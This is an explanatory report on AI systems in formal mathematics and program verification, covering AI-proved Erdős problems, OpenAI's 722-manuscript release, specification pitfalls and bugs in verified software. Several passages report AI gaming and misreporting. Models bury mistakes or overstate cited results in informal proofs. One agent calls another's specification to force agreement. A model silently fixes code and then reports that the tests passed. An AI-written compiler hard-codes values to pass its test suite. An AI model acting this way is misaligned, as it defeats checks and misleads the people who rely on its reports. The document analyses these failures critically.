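| Translation | the problem, an informal proof and often the formal statement | the formal proof | skill in translating and in filling gaps |
| Proving a given statement | the formal statement | the argument and the formal proof | ability to find a proof, and a new result if nobody had one |
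| Answering a question | the question in ordinary language | the formal statement, argument and proof | also an ability to state problems formally, if outsiders confirm the statement |
| Choosing the question | at most a field to work in | everything else | also judgement about what to ask, if mathematicians find the result worthwhile |

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) tests whether AI systems can translate published proofs into Lean. Its 50 theorems come from a leading journal, and by 2 October the best entrant, Axiom Prover, had formalised 40 of them. This shows that a system can turn a difficult argument into Lean, but not that it could have found the argument.

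Different systems may do different steps of the loop. In December 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its agent Aletheia had solved the main case of Erdős problem 1051, with a proof in ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues later used LeanMarathon to formalise the research paper on the problem in 8,513 lines of Lean. AI systems found and formalised the argument, but people specified the target theorem between those two steps.

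A proof counts as a new result only if nobody has published one before. Lean cannot check this, and Jiang and colleagues warn against treating a valid proof as a new contribution. Someone has to search the literature for an earlier proof.

An accepted proof shows that the system can correct errors after Lean reports them, but not that it can detect them on its own. To measure that ability, one could ask the system to judge each informal proof before Lean checks it, then count the errors it missed and the correct proofs it rejected.

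### What a checked proof leaves unknown about the model

The kernel checks only the proof term, not the model's notes, failed attempts or explanations. For example, a model might incorrectly write that one case of a theorem follows "by symmetry", while a tactic in its Lean file proves the case by calculation. The theorem would still be proved.

A checked proof is also weak evidence that the model is usually right. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a certain kind of theorem, and its developers run 500 independent attempts. There is a 99% chance that at least one passes, and that proof is as valid as any other. But if a user asks the same model an equally hard question that nobody can formalise, about 99% of its answers will be wrong and no checker will filter them out.

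An accepted proof also doesn't show that a model is honest, because a model that writes whatever will get its work accepted would have to submit a valid proof too. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says of current models' informal proofs that "the models are not very honest." They may cite a known result as though it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Lean would reject a proof that depended on either, but the model could still do the same in an essay. Failed runs give better evidence, because they show whether the system admits that it has no proof or claims one anyway.

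A checked proof is some evidence of a system's ability. If specialists have failed to solve a problem for decades, a system is very unlikely to solve it by luck. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement by mathematicians and other scholars, notes that developers who train models on checked proofs often assume this ability extends beyond mathematics. Only tests on other kinds of tasks can show whether it does.

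### Nine Erdős problems

AlphaProof Nexus proved statements that people had given it. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran it on 353 Erdős problems from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of open problems stated in Lean. It solved nine. For each problem, the system had to find both the argument and the Lean proof. It stopped if it had no proof after 3,000 episodes, each a working session by a language model. After every success, experts confirmed that the Lean statement matched the original question.

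The nine results come from seven numbered problems, because two have two parts. Two of the results concern variants of the listed problems, and one of those variants is a more general question that Erdős did not pose. Even so, some of the questions had been open for decades, including both parts of problem 12, which dates from 1970.

People also helped correct the statements. Two of the original problems did not specify the kind of density. The system first found proofs for natural density, which is the limit, as N grows, of the proportion of whole numbers up to N that belong to a set. This limit does not always exist. The wording was then changed to "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other, both of which always exist, and the system solved the new versions too. Lean had reported no error in the first proofs, so someone had to recognise that they answered an unintended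 question.

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem, plus about $60 for AlphaProof's computing. They acknowledge that this leaves out most of the search cost, since they also paid for the 344 failed attempts. If every attempt had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per success. The real figure may be higher, because failed attempts could run until they reached the limit.

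In a second experiment, the AI did more of the work. Gemini wrote Lean statements for 492 open questions from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Before attempting a conjecture, the system had to prove that the formal definition gave the first few terms of the sequence. This check catches a wrong definition of the sequence but not a mistake in the conjecture, such as "always" in place of "eventually". The system produced 44 proofs that people then confirmed were correctly stated and new.

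### From a question to a checked proof

In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro found an informal solution to Erdős problem 728, and Harmonic's prover Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognised case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem that had no earlier solution in the literature. But someone still had to choose an interpretation of the vaguely worded problem and run Aristotle on GPT-5.2 Pro's answer.

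Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), a group led from Peking University, connected the two stages in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*. Their first system, Rethlas, works in ordinary language. One agent writes a proof, and another looks for gaps and checks that the cited theorems exist and apply. If the second agent finds a fault, the first revises the proof. Both agents normally use GPT-5.4, so they may overlook the same mistake. A second system, Archon, translates the accepted proof into Lean, where the kernel can catch errors that both agents missed.

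The group gave Rethlas a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. Rethlas searched a database of 13.6 million mathematical statements and found a technical result that was key to its proof. Archon formalised the proof, filling gaps in the argument and in the works it cited, and the formal version passed Comparator. Ju and colleagues report "essentially no human involvement", but people chose the problem, and readers still have to check that the final Lean statement means what was intended.

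This is strong evidence that a loop from question to proof can close, but one success on a problem the developers chose doesn't show how often it will. Archon also formalised two other research-level proofs, one alone and the other after a one-sentence hint from a person. The hint was small, but it may have made the proof possible, so the second case was not a closed loop.

OpenAI divided the work differently in August. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found solutions to ten problems using roughly $2,000 worth of tokens, a figure that covers only the search for solutions. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised each argument.

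All ten results came with Lean proofs that used only the standard axioms, but *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) reports that one was still in dispute four weeks later. That result was a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain groups can be recovered from algebras built from them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of October 2026 was much larger. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something publishable for about 9% of the problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI itself decided what was significant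 enough to publish.

OpenAI said the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, nearly every paper also came from a single prompt to a single agent. People also edited one of the exceptions, a paper about the Riemann zeta function, for readability.

Outsiders cannot yet confirm this account. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem, although its independent advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose such details. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann proof, said people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until they can use the model to repeat the results.

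It is also unclear who chose the questions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of them itself, because those questions seemed too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, to have come from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model did more of the work than a system that receives its problems from people, but nobody has shown that they are right.

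#### How many have Lean proofs

Estimates of how many main results were stated in Lean depend on what is counted. Of the 722 manuscripts, 290 came with Lean code, but by Buzzard's count about 38 of those did not state the paper's main theorem in Lean. That leaves about 252, or 35% of the manuscripts. Infobae puts the figure at about 42% of the main results, based on OpenAI's repository. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 of the families and labelled 19 as having a formal version of their headline result, but did not compile the code.

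Between a third and a half of the release therefore seems to have a formal proof of its main result. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) gives a larger number, 524, but this counts projects in the repository rather than manuscripts. Aryal compiled 96 of these projects, chosen at random, on a laptop.

#### Errors in the release

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses. Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on the sign error, so the withdrawn manuscripts presumably had no complete formal proof of the affected claims.

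Accounts differ on who found the mistakes. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found them in an internal audit, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts. Either way, the correction came after publication, so it does not show that the model could correct its own work during the original runs.

Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the papers without Lean proofs. Experts will need time to find them. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

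### A test that would settle a claim of autonomy

People outside the company should choose the problems before the run begins. The First Proof challenge did this with ten research questions, which the experts who set them had already solved. But its answers were in ordinary language. Litt estimates that the models together solved "maybe eight", but says they also produced thousands of pages of garbage. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such answers are hard to verify without expert review. Requiring Lean proofs would remove much of that review. Outsiders could also draw the problems at random, as *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) did with mathematical conjectures, so that nobody could favour easy ones.

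The same outsiders should write a reference statement in Lean for each problem and keep it secret. The system would receive only the question in ordinary language and write its own formal statement, which experts would then compare with the reference.

Even the reference statements need careful checking. People wrote and reviewed all 50 statements in the *Annals* collection by hand, but AI audits found mistakes in 11. For seven other papers, the audits found that the printed theorem was false because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. *Formal Conjectures* contained 3,604 statements in October 2026, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections to faulty ones.

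Once the run begins, the developers should not change the software. They should log every human action, including hints, restarts and decisions to spend more. Their report should cover every problem attempted, including failures, and the total cost of all attempts. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

Outsiders should then run Comparator and several independently written checkers, and search the literature for earlier solutions. They should also repeat some of the runs, which requires access to the model. It would help to include some false claims among the problems and to record the system's confidence in each informal proof before Lean checks it. The results would show how well the system recognises its own errors and whether it admits failure.

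Suppose a system solved 10 of 50 randomly chosen problems under these rules, with no human action in the log. This would show that it can solve problems of that kind without human help, with a success rate probably between 10% and 34%.

AlphaProof Nexus meets some of these conditions. Its developers reported the total number of Erdős problems they attempted and published the proofs. But the system received the formal statements, and several of its developers, including Moritz Firsching and Eric Wieser, also worked on the collection that supplied them.

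### Proofs that nobody understands

A system could pass this test with proofs that no mathematician can follow. Mathematicians disagree about how much such proofs would be worth.

The *Leiden Declaration* holds that proofs should give certainty and also convey "understanding of why their conclusions are true". It suggests that mathematical organisations could require human descriptions of the central arguments in results from automated tools. It also warns that researchers may start to favour questions because machines can answer them, rather than because experts consider them important. The declaration recommends formal verification where appropriate, and its endorsers include the International Mathematical Union and the Mathlib Initiative, which works on formal proof.

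According to Infobae, the Association for Human Mathematics responded to the 722 manuscripts by calling on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and said that publishing so many files at once demonstrated power rather than scholarship. Part of this objection would remain even if every proof were correct, because other people would still have to read the papers and work out which ones matter. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him.

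Litt is more relaxed about the future. Discussing a thought experiment about his profession, he told Scientific American that his job would not change, because "the job now is to try to understand things." On this view, a machine that supplied proofs would give mathematicians more to understand.

Others point out that people can explain a checked proof afterwards. The write-up of Erdős problem 728 explains in ordinary language an argument that began as a Lean proof. AlphaProof Nexus proved a faster rate of convergence for an optimisation algorithm, and the system's developers translated that proof into a readable paper. Other researchers have since extended the result, so they evidently learned something from it. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that even failed attempts helped mathematicians, who could concentrate on the unproved goals without rechecking the rest.

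How much work it takes to explain a proof depends partly on how the proof uses lemmas. In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen showed that, in standard systems of logic, every proof has a version without lemmas, though that version may be much longer. Lemmas are therefore not needed to prove a theorem, but they help people by dividing the argument into manageable ideas.

Aryal compared how well OpenAI's proofs and Mathlib's use intermediate claims. These claims made the proof longer in 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Aryal also calculated how much shorter each proof could be if every repeated piece were proved once and reused. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving and Mathlib's achieved 73%. Among proofs that used no automatic tactics, the figures were 55% for OpenAI and 86% for Mathlib.

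These figures measure the structure of proofs, not how well people understand them, and Mathlib is a demanding comparison because its contributors review and polish their work. Still, the figures suggest that explaining a machine's proof often means reorganising it, because a direct translation into English would keep intermediate claims that the argument doesn't need.

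## Deciding what to prove about a program and what to assume

Mathematicians usually agree on what a famous conjecture claims before anyone proves it, but most programs have no such agreed statement. Their developers have a rough idea of what the code should do, some tests and perhaps some documentation. Someone has to turn these into a specification before a proof assistant can help. They must also decide which parts of the system to prove things about and which to assume are correct.

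### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

A function's specification usually has two parts. The precondition states what must be true of the input, and the postcondition states how the output must relate to it. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, includes a function that removes the element at position k from an array. Positions start at 0, so the precondition is that k is less than the array's length. The postcondition is that the result is one element shorter, the elements before position k are unchanged, and every later element has moved one place to the left. For an array of five elements and k = 5, the precondition is false and the theorem guarantees nothing. Anyone who calls the function must therefore prove that k is in range.

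An invariant is a fact that stays true while a program runs. Loops need invariants because a tool can't follow a loop through every possible number of repetitions. This Dafny program calculates 2n by repeated addition:

```dafny
method Double(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r == 2 * n
{
  r := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n && r == 2 * i
  {
    r := r + 2;
    i := i + 1;
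  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition. From the program and its specification, Dafny generates statements to prove, called verification conditions:

- The invariant holds at the start: 0 ≤ n and 0 = 2 × 0.
- Each pass preserves it: if i < n and r = 2i, then i + 1 ≤ n and r + 2 = 2(i + 1).
- It implies the postcondition when the loop ends: if i ≤ n, i ≥ n and r = 2i, then r = 2n.

By induction, these conditions cover every n. Another condition, that n − i shrinks on each pass, shows that the loop ends. None of the conditions contains a loop, so a solver or proof assistant can treat them as ordinary mathematics. If the programmer left `i <= n` out of the invariant, the last condition on the list would fail, because the invariant would no longer rule out `i > n`. The program would still be correct, but Dafny couldn't prove it.

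Data can have invariants too. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decoder for the Zstandard compression format, written in Lean. For one type of block, the decoder reads the first byte, which would be an error if the block were empty. A short theorem shows that these blocks always contain exactly one byte, so the program needs no runtime check. In most languages, a programmer would record this assumption in a comment, if at all.

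### Automatic solvers and proofs inside Lean

Dafny and Verus, a similar tool for Rust, pass these conditions to an automatic solver. The programmer helps with hints such as loop invariants. For `Double`, the solver needs no more help. But Ye and colleagues point out that solvers handle only some kinds of statement and give little information about why a proof failed. ImperialViolet reports that in F*, another language that relies on a solver, a harmless-looking condition can keep the solver running for hours with no sign of whether it will finish, and that regular users learn to write their code to suit the solver.

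Other tools generate verification conditions inside Lean. Automatic tactics can prove the easy ones, and a person or an AI system can see the remaining goals and work on them.

| Tool | Programs it handles | How the conditions get proved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | programs in the Dafny language | by the solver Z3, through an intermediate tool called Boogie |
| Verus | Rust | by an automatic solver |
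| Aeneas | safe Rust, translated into Lean functions | in Lean |
| Velvet | programs with Dafny-style specifications | in Lean |
| mvcgen | Lean programs that work step by step, like `Double` | in Lean |

In *Creator of Lean*, an interview on The Peterman Pod, de Moura describes two ways to bring a program from another language into Lean. The first is to translate each program into a Lean function and prove theorems about that function. Aeneas does this translation for safe Rust, the part of Rust in which the compiler rules out most memory errors. If Aeneas mistranslated an operation, a theorem could hold for the Lean function but not for the Rust program. The second is to describe the whole programming language in Lean and treat each program as data. This removes the translation into Lean functions, but someone has to describe correctly how every construct in the language behaves.

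Proof assistants used to be slow at this work. According to slides from a 2026 Lean talk, Velvet ran at about a third of Dafny's speed until its developers moved it to a new framework for handling large numbers of conditions, after which it beat Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks. The results are preliminary and come from Lean's own developers, but if they hold up, users will no longer have to give up speed to get proofs that a small kernel can check.

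### The sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output is in order. This program meets it:

```lean
def emptySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem emptySort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (emptySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that each element is at most as large as every element after it. An empty list has no elements to compare, so the condition holds automatically. The usual repair is to require that the output is also a rearrangement of the input, which Lean calls `Perm`:

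```lean
def SortSpec (input output : List Nat) : Prop :=
  output.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ output.Perm input
```

The exact wording of the second condition matters. An author might instead require that the same values occur in both lists, or that the lists have the same length. For the input [3, 1, 3], these conditions give different results:

| Output | In order | Same values occur | Same length | Rearrangement |
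|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 3] (correct) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| [3, 1, 3] | no | yes | yes | yes |
| [] | yes | no | no | no |
| [1, 3] | yes | yes | no | no |
| [1, 1, 3] | yes | yes | yes | no |

The output [1, 1, 3] is wrong but passes every test except the last. For lists of numbers, `SortSpec` allows exactly one output for each input. But if a program sorts customer records by date, a similar specification would allow records with the same date to appear in any order. If an application needs to keep their original order, the specification must also require that.

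`SortSpec` also leaves out several things that a user may care about:

- **Running time.** A program could try every possible order until it found a sorted one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. ImperialViolet's decoder is ten times slower than the standard one, and its theorems don't cover speed.
- **Memory.** A function that is correct on paper may run out of memory on a long list.
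- **Side effects.** In many languages, a sorting function could also overwrite its input or send a copy of it elsewhere.
- **Secrecy.** The time a program takes may reveal something about the data.

A much more impressive theorem can have the same weakness. AI agents translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean under the name lean-zip. They proved that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original. This theorem would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged and so compress nothing. But the agents' code also had to pass zlib's own tests, which such functions would presumably fail.

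### Testing a specification

*Intent Formalization* (2026) calls a specification sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Developers can test a specification for both properties on examples before anyone has written the program.

*SpecRL* (2026) discusses a faulty specification for a function that returns the largest element m of an array. Its precondition is that the array has more than one element, and its postcondition is m ≥ 0. The precondition wrongly excludes the array [4], whose maximum is 4. The postcondition rejects the correct answer for [−5, −3], which is −3, and accepts the wrong answer 100 for [2, 7]. SpecRL has a language model propose plausible wrong outputs, such as values off by one, and scores a specification by the share of them it rejects.

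Another system, described in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), automatically searches in Lean for wrong outputs that a specification accepts. It tries random outputs first and then small changes to the correct one. The small changes matter because random lists are rarely in order, so even the weak sorting specification would reject most random lists. But the method assumes that each input has only one correct output, so it would wrongly report a fault in the specification for customer records.

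*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) warns that catching a deliberately broken program shows only that a specification rejects at least one of that program's wrong outputs. It may still accept others. The paper's tests therefore include wrong answers that people submitted to programming contests, as well as AI-generated ones.

#### Breaking the program

One can test a specification by deliberately breaking a verified program and seeing whether it still passes verification. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, did this with IronFleet, a verified library that keeps copies of a service consistent across several machines. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and a server should act on it only once. IronFleet handled this correctly, but it still passed verification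 after the researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, so the specification did not require it.

They then built a tool that makes random changes and looks for ones that pass. It needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average to rediscover this gap, depending on which function it altered. They also found the gap without changing the program, by proving that, for a simple counter built on IronFleet, the specification allowed a single operation to take the counter to any value. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug.

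#### Comparing with another program

De Moura suggests using a slow, simple program as the specification. The programmer writes this program, then asks an AI system for a fast one and a proof that the two always agree. A simple program is often easier to write than a logical description, and it gives a definite answer for every input. But any mistake in the simple program becomes a requirement for the fast one.

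When developers rewrite existing code without changing what it does, a tool can derive the specification automatically:

```lean
∀ x, newVersion x = oldVersion x
```

If the old version of a function serves as the specification for its rewrite, nobody has to explain what the function is for. But the new version will keep the old one's bugs, and the specification is useless if the rewrite was meant to change the behaviour. For a program with side effects, someone also has to decide what counts as the same behaviour, such as whether the wording of error messages matters. The blog ImperialViolet describes an attempt to prove that hand-optimised machine code matched Lean functions. It worked for tiny functions, but neither the blogger nor several language models could get it to work on larger ones.

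Two AI agents can also formalise the same text separately. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent writes a Dafny specification of some eligibility rules, and another writes the program. If the program passes verification, the agents have probably read the rules in the same way. But the second agent can cheat by having its program call the first agent's specification, which guarantees agreement. An audit searches for such calls and excludes those cases from the results. Even without such calls, agreement is limited evidence if the two models are similar.

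### How well AI systems write specifications

OpenAI's o3, the best model in VERINA's 2025 tests, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but a sound and complete specification of what the program should do for only 52.3%. A typical task has only five valid examples and twelve invalid ones to test a specification against, so some accepted specifications may still have had faults.

CLEVER, another benchmark, requires a model to prove that its specification is equivalent to a reference written by people. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects that success rates are very low and that a failure is hard to interpret, because the specification may be wrong or the model may have failed to find the proof.

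The COINS test uses the proof assistant Rocq and 164 Python programming problems. It requires proofs about particular inputs and outputs, which are easier than proofs about all possible inputs. A specification passes if a model can prove that it accepts all the correct examples, about 756 per problem, and cannot prove that it accepts any of ten wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 46 of its 164 specifications (28%) passing. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 1%.

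These scores probably understate the quality of the specifications. When Yang and colleagues ran the correct examples on specifications that experts had written and reviewed, the best model completed the proofs for only 50 of the 164, so a set of entirely correct specifications might score about 30%. But other features of the test make it easier. COINS requires no proof when a model judges that a specification rejects a wrong output. The models also saw a working program for each problem, which someone asking for new code would not have.

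Both sets of results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

### The rest of the trusted base

A theorem about a program describes the program's source code or a model of it, but the user runs machine code on a physical computer. The trusted base includes everything needed to get from the source code or model to the running program.

The compiler may translate source code into machine code incorrectly. SampCert, a verified tool that Amazon uses to add random noise to private data, avoids Lean's compiler. According to the Lean slides, SampCert's developers wrote their own program to extract the code that customers run. Users therefore have to trust the extraction program instead of Lean's compiler.

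The compiled program also depends on a runtime (the supporting code that manages memory and reads files), the operating system and the hardware. Attackers can change the contents of some memory chips by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, and a proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't cover such attacks. Bernstein (2023) warns in *Verifying leangoppa* that checking a Lean proof also relies on a large trusted base. The separate checkers described earlier reduce that base.

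Most verified programs also work alongside unverified code. Google developers are building Anneal, a tool for Rust code that bypasses the compiler's safety checks. It lets a programmer declare an operation's preconditions and postconditions as an axiom. A reviewer can then find the assumption and a tester can look for cases where it fails, though declaring it doesn't make the operation any safer.

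#### Cedar: testing the model against the real code

Developers sometimes prove theorems about a model of a system and then write the production code separately. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, argues that such code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions, even if the design is proven. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is correct for any system where nothing connects the model to the code.

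Cedar is Amazon's language for writing rules about who may access what. Its developers prove properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean, but customers use a separate version written in Rust. Automated tests compare the two by running both on large numbers of random rules and requests and reporting any difference.

The theorems cover every input to the Lean model, while the tests cover only the inputs tried. Suppose the two versions disagree on one input in a million. A thousand independent random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the disagreement, a million would have a 63% chance, and ten million would almost certainly find it. Random testing is therefore good at ruling out common differences, but an attacker can look for the rare input that the tests missed.

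### Where people have found bugs in verified software

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 bugs found by testing 11 compilers with randomly generated C programs. One was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles. Six bugs made CompCert silently produce wrong code, and all six were in the unproved front end, which reads the source program. One made a program report that −1 was greater than a number that could only be 0 or 1.

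Two more bugs arose because CompCert's model of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The next program in the chain rejected the faulty instructions, so no wrong code resulted. The researchers also found a handful of crashes. But they found no bugs in CompCert's optimising stages, where every other compiler they tested had some. CompCert's developer had extended the proof to part of the front end in the version then under development, and the researchers found no wrong-code bugs in that version after about six years of processor time.

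Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months examining IronFleet and two other verified distributed systems, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols that keep the machines consistent. The table compares this study with the CompCert results and a 2026 test of lean-zip.

| Software | In the proved part | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | no bugs in the optimising stages | 6 in the unproved front end, 2 from the processor model, a handful of crashes |
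| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | no bugs in the protocols | 11 in or around the code that connects the proved part to the network and disk, 3 in the verification tools, 2 in specifications |
| lean-zip | no memory errors | 1 in Lean's runtime, 1 in the unproved archive reader |

The 11 bugs in the connecting code mostly came from false assumptions about the outside world. Verdi, for example, used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check whether a client's text contained any, so one request could be read as several commands. Verdi also ran out of stack memory when one machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function responsible came from verified code, but the proof didn't cover memory use.

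The bugs in the verification tools were potentially more serious. If the solver crashed, IronFleet's build tool could report that a program had passed verification, even if the program was wrong. The mistake was in the code that read the solver's output, not in the solver's reasoning or the program's proof.

Fonseca and colleagues also counted 12 protocol bugs reported in one year in four widely used unverified systems. They caution against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But they plausibly suggest that verification helps because a mistake in proved code survives only if the specification or the verification tool has a matching mistake that hides it.

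kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the lean-zip test, carried out with a Claude agent. The agent received the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it wouldn't give up on a program it knew to be verified. It ran about 106 million tests on malformed and random files.

A 156-byte file with a stated data size of several exabytes made the unproved archive reader request that much memory and crash. The agent found an arithmetic error in Lean's runtime that affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and may write far more than that. Every Lean program that stores bytes, including those with complete proofs, relies on this runtime function.

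The absence of memory errors in lean-zip itself is encouraging, but its theorems may not be the main reason for it. Lean's type system prevents most memory errors even in programs that nobody has proved anything about. The tests also looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so they provide little evidence about whether lean-zip ever returns the wrong data.

De Moura says in his interview that there is no point in testing a property once it has been proved, which is reasonable for the property itself. But all the bugs in these three studies lay outside what the theorems covered, so testing is most useful on the specification, the tools and the connecting code. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only these parts, and it detects 13 of their 16 bugs. In the systems they studied, the connecting code was typically only a few hundred lines long.

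### Formal code can be sloppy too

Formal code can be correct but badly written. Whether a function works through a list from the front or the back may not change its output, but it can make a later proof easy or nearly impossible. An AI system that doesn't recognise this may spend a day on a hopeless proof instead of rewriting the function.

A model can also prove something about the wrong program. If it can't verify a complicated program, it may write a simpler version and prove that correct, even though the bugs were probably in the complicated parts. If someone asks it to test a faulty sorting function, it may fix the function first without saying so, then report that the tests passed. A translation into Lean may assume that the original program always finishes, which makes the theorem worthless if the program sometimes runs forever.

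One answer is to write the program in Lean from the start, so there is no translation to get wrong. This is practical for some large projects, such as Amazon's compiler for AI chips, which is half a million lines of Lean. But most existing software is in other languages, and most programmers don't know Lean. Writing in Lean also doesn't help if the specification leaves out something the user wanted.

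Others reply that proof assistants are still much closer to being reliable against a dishonest author than any other way of checking code, and that developers can fix the remaining weaknesses. A sensible precaution is for a person to write the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible. The person will still make mistakes, but those mistakes are less likely to make the AI system's job easier.

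This works best when the specification is much shorter than the program. In VERINA, the median specification is 4 lines long and the median program is 9, but the longest specification is 62 lines and the longest program is 38. A specification that also covered the compiler, the chip or the machinery a program controls would leave fewer assumptions unstated, but a person would have even more to read and check.

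## AI systems that write code together with its proof

Once a person has written a specification, an AI system can write both the program and the proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this vericoding and contrasts it with vibe coding, in which a model writes code from a description in ordinary language, without a proof that the code is correct.

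Other tasks give the system either more or less to start with. In DafnyBench, the program and its specification already exist, and the system adds only the loop invariants and other hints that Dafny needs to complete the proof. VERINA and CLEVER, in their full form, supply a description in English, and the system writes the specification, the program and the proof. Having the system write all three saves the most work, but someone then has to check that the specification is right.

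### The loop of coding and proving

Suppose the specification asks for a function `total` that adds up a list of numbers. Lean already has such a function, `List.sum`, so the theorem takes one line to state. A model might first write a program that keeps a running total:

```lean
def addUp : Nat → List Nat → Nat
  | acc, [] => acc
  | acc, x :: xs => addUp (acc + x) xs

def total (xs : List Nat) : Nat := addUp 0 xs

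theorem total_correct (xs : List Nat) : total xs = xs.sum := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => simp [total, addUp]
  | cons x xs ih => simp [total, addUp, ih]   -- fails
```

The program is correct, but Lean rejects the last line and shows what is left to prove:

```
ih : total xs = xs.sum
⊢ addUp x xs = x + xs.sum
```

The assumption `ih` covers only running totals that start at 0, and this one starts at x. The model can repair the proof by first proving a more general fact, for any starting value:

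```lean
theorem addUp_correct (acc : Nat) (xs : List Nat) :
    addUp acc xs = acc + xs.sum := by
  induction xs generalizing acc with
  | nil => simp [addUp]
  | cons x xs ih => simp [addUp, ih, Nat.add_assoc]
```

The AI system can also change the program so that the simple induction works, by having `total` add x to the total of the remaining list instead of keeping a running total. But that version needs more memory on a long list, because it can't do each addition until it has summed the rest of the list. The specification doesn't cover memory use, so Lean accepts either version.

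In the tests by Bursuc and colleagues, the model fills gaps in a file that contains the specification. A program rejects known ways of cheating, such as using `sorry` or changing a postcondition to "true". Dafny, Verus or Lean then checks the file. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again. On most tasks it gets five attempts, and it may change both the code and the proof each time. VERINA and CLEVER require the code before the proof, so a model can't choose its program to suit the proof.

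Some tasks also come with ordinary tests, which the model doesn't see because it could otherwise easily write code that passes only those tests. For example, AI agents at Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks, and according to de Moura's *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), it contains hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite.

### How often the models succeed

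The vericoding benchmark has 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They come from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries. Models translated many of them from one language to another. After removing faulty and badly formatted tasks, Bursuc and colleagues tested nine general models, with these results:

| Test | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
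|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, proof only (DafnyBench) | 782 | 89.2%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 96.8% |
| Dafny, code and proof | about 2,330 | 67.5%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 82.2% |
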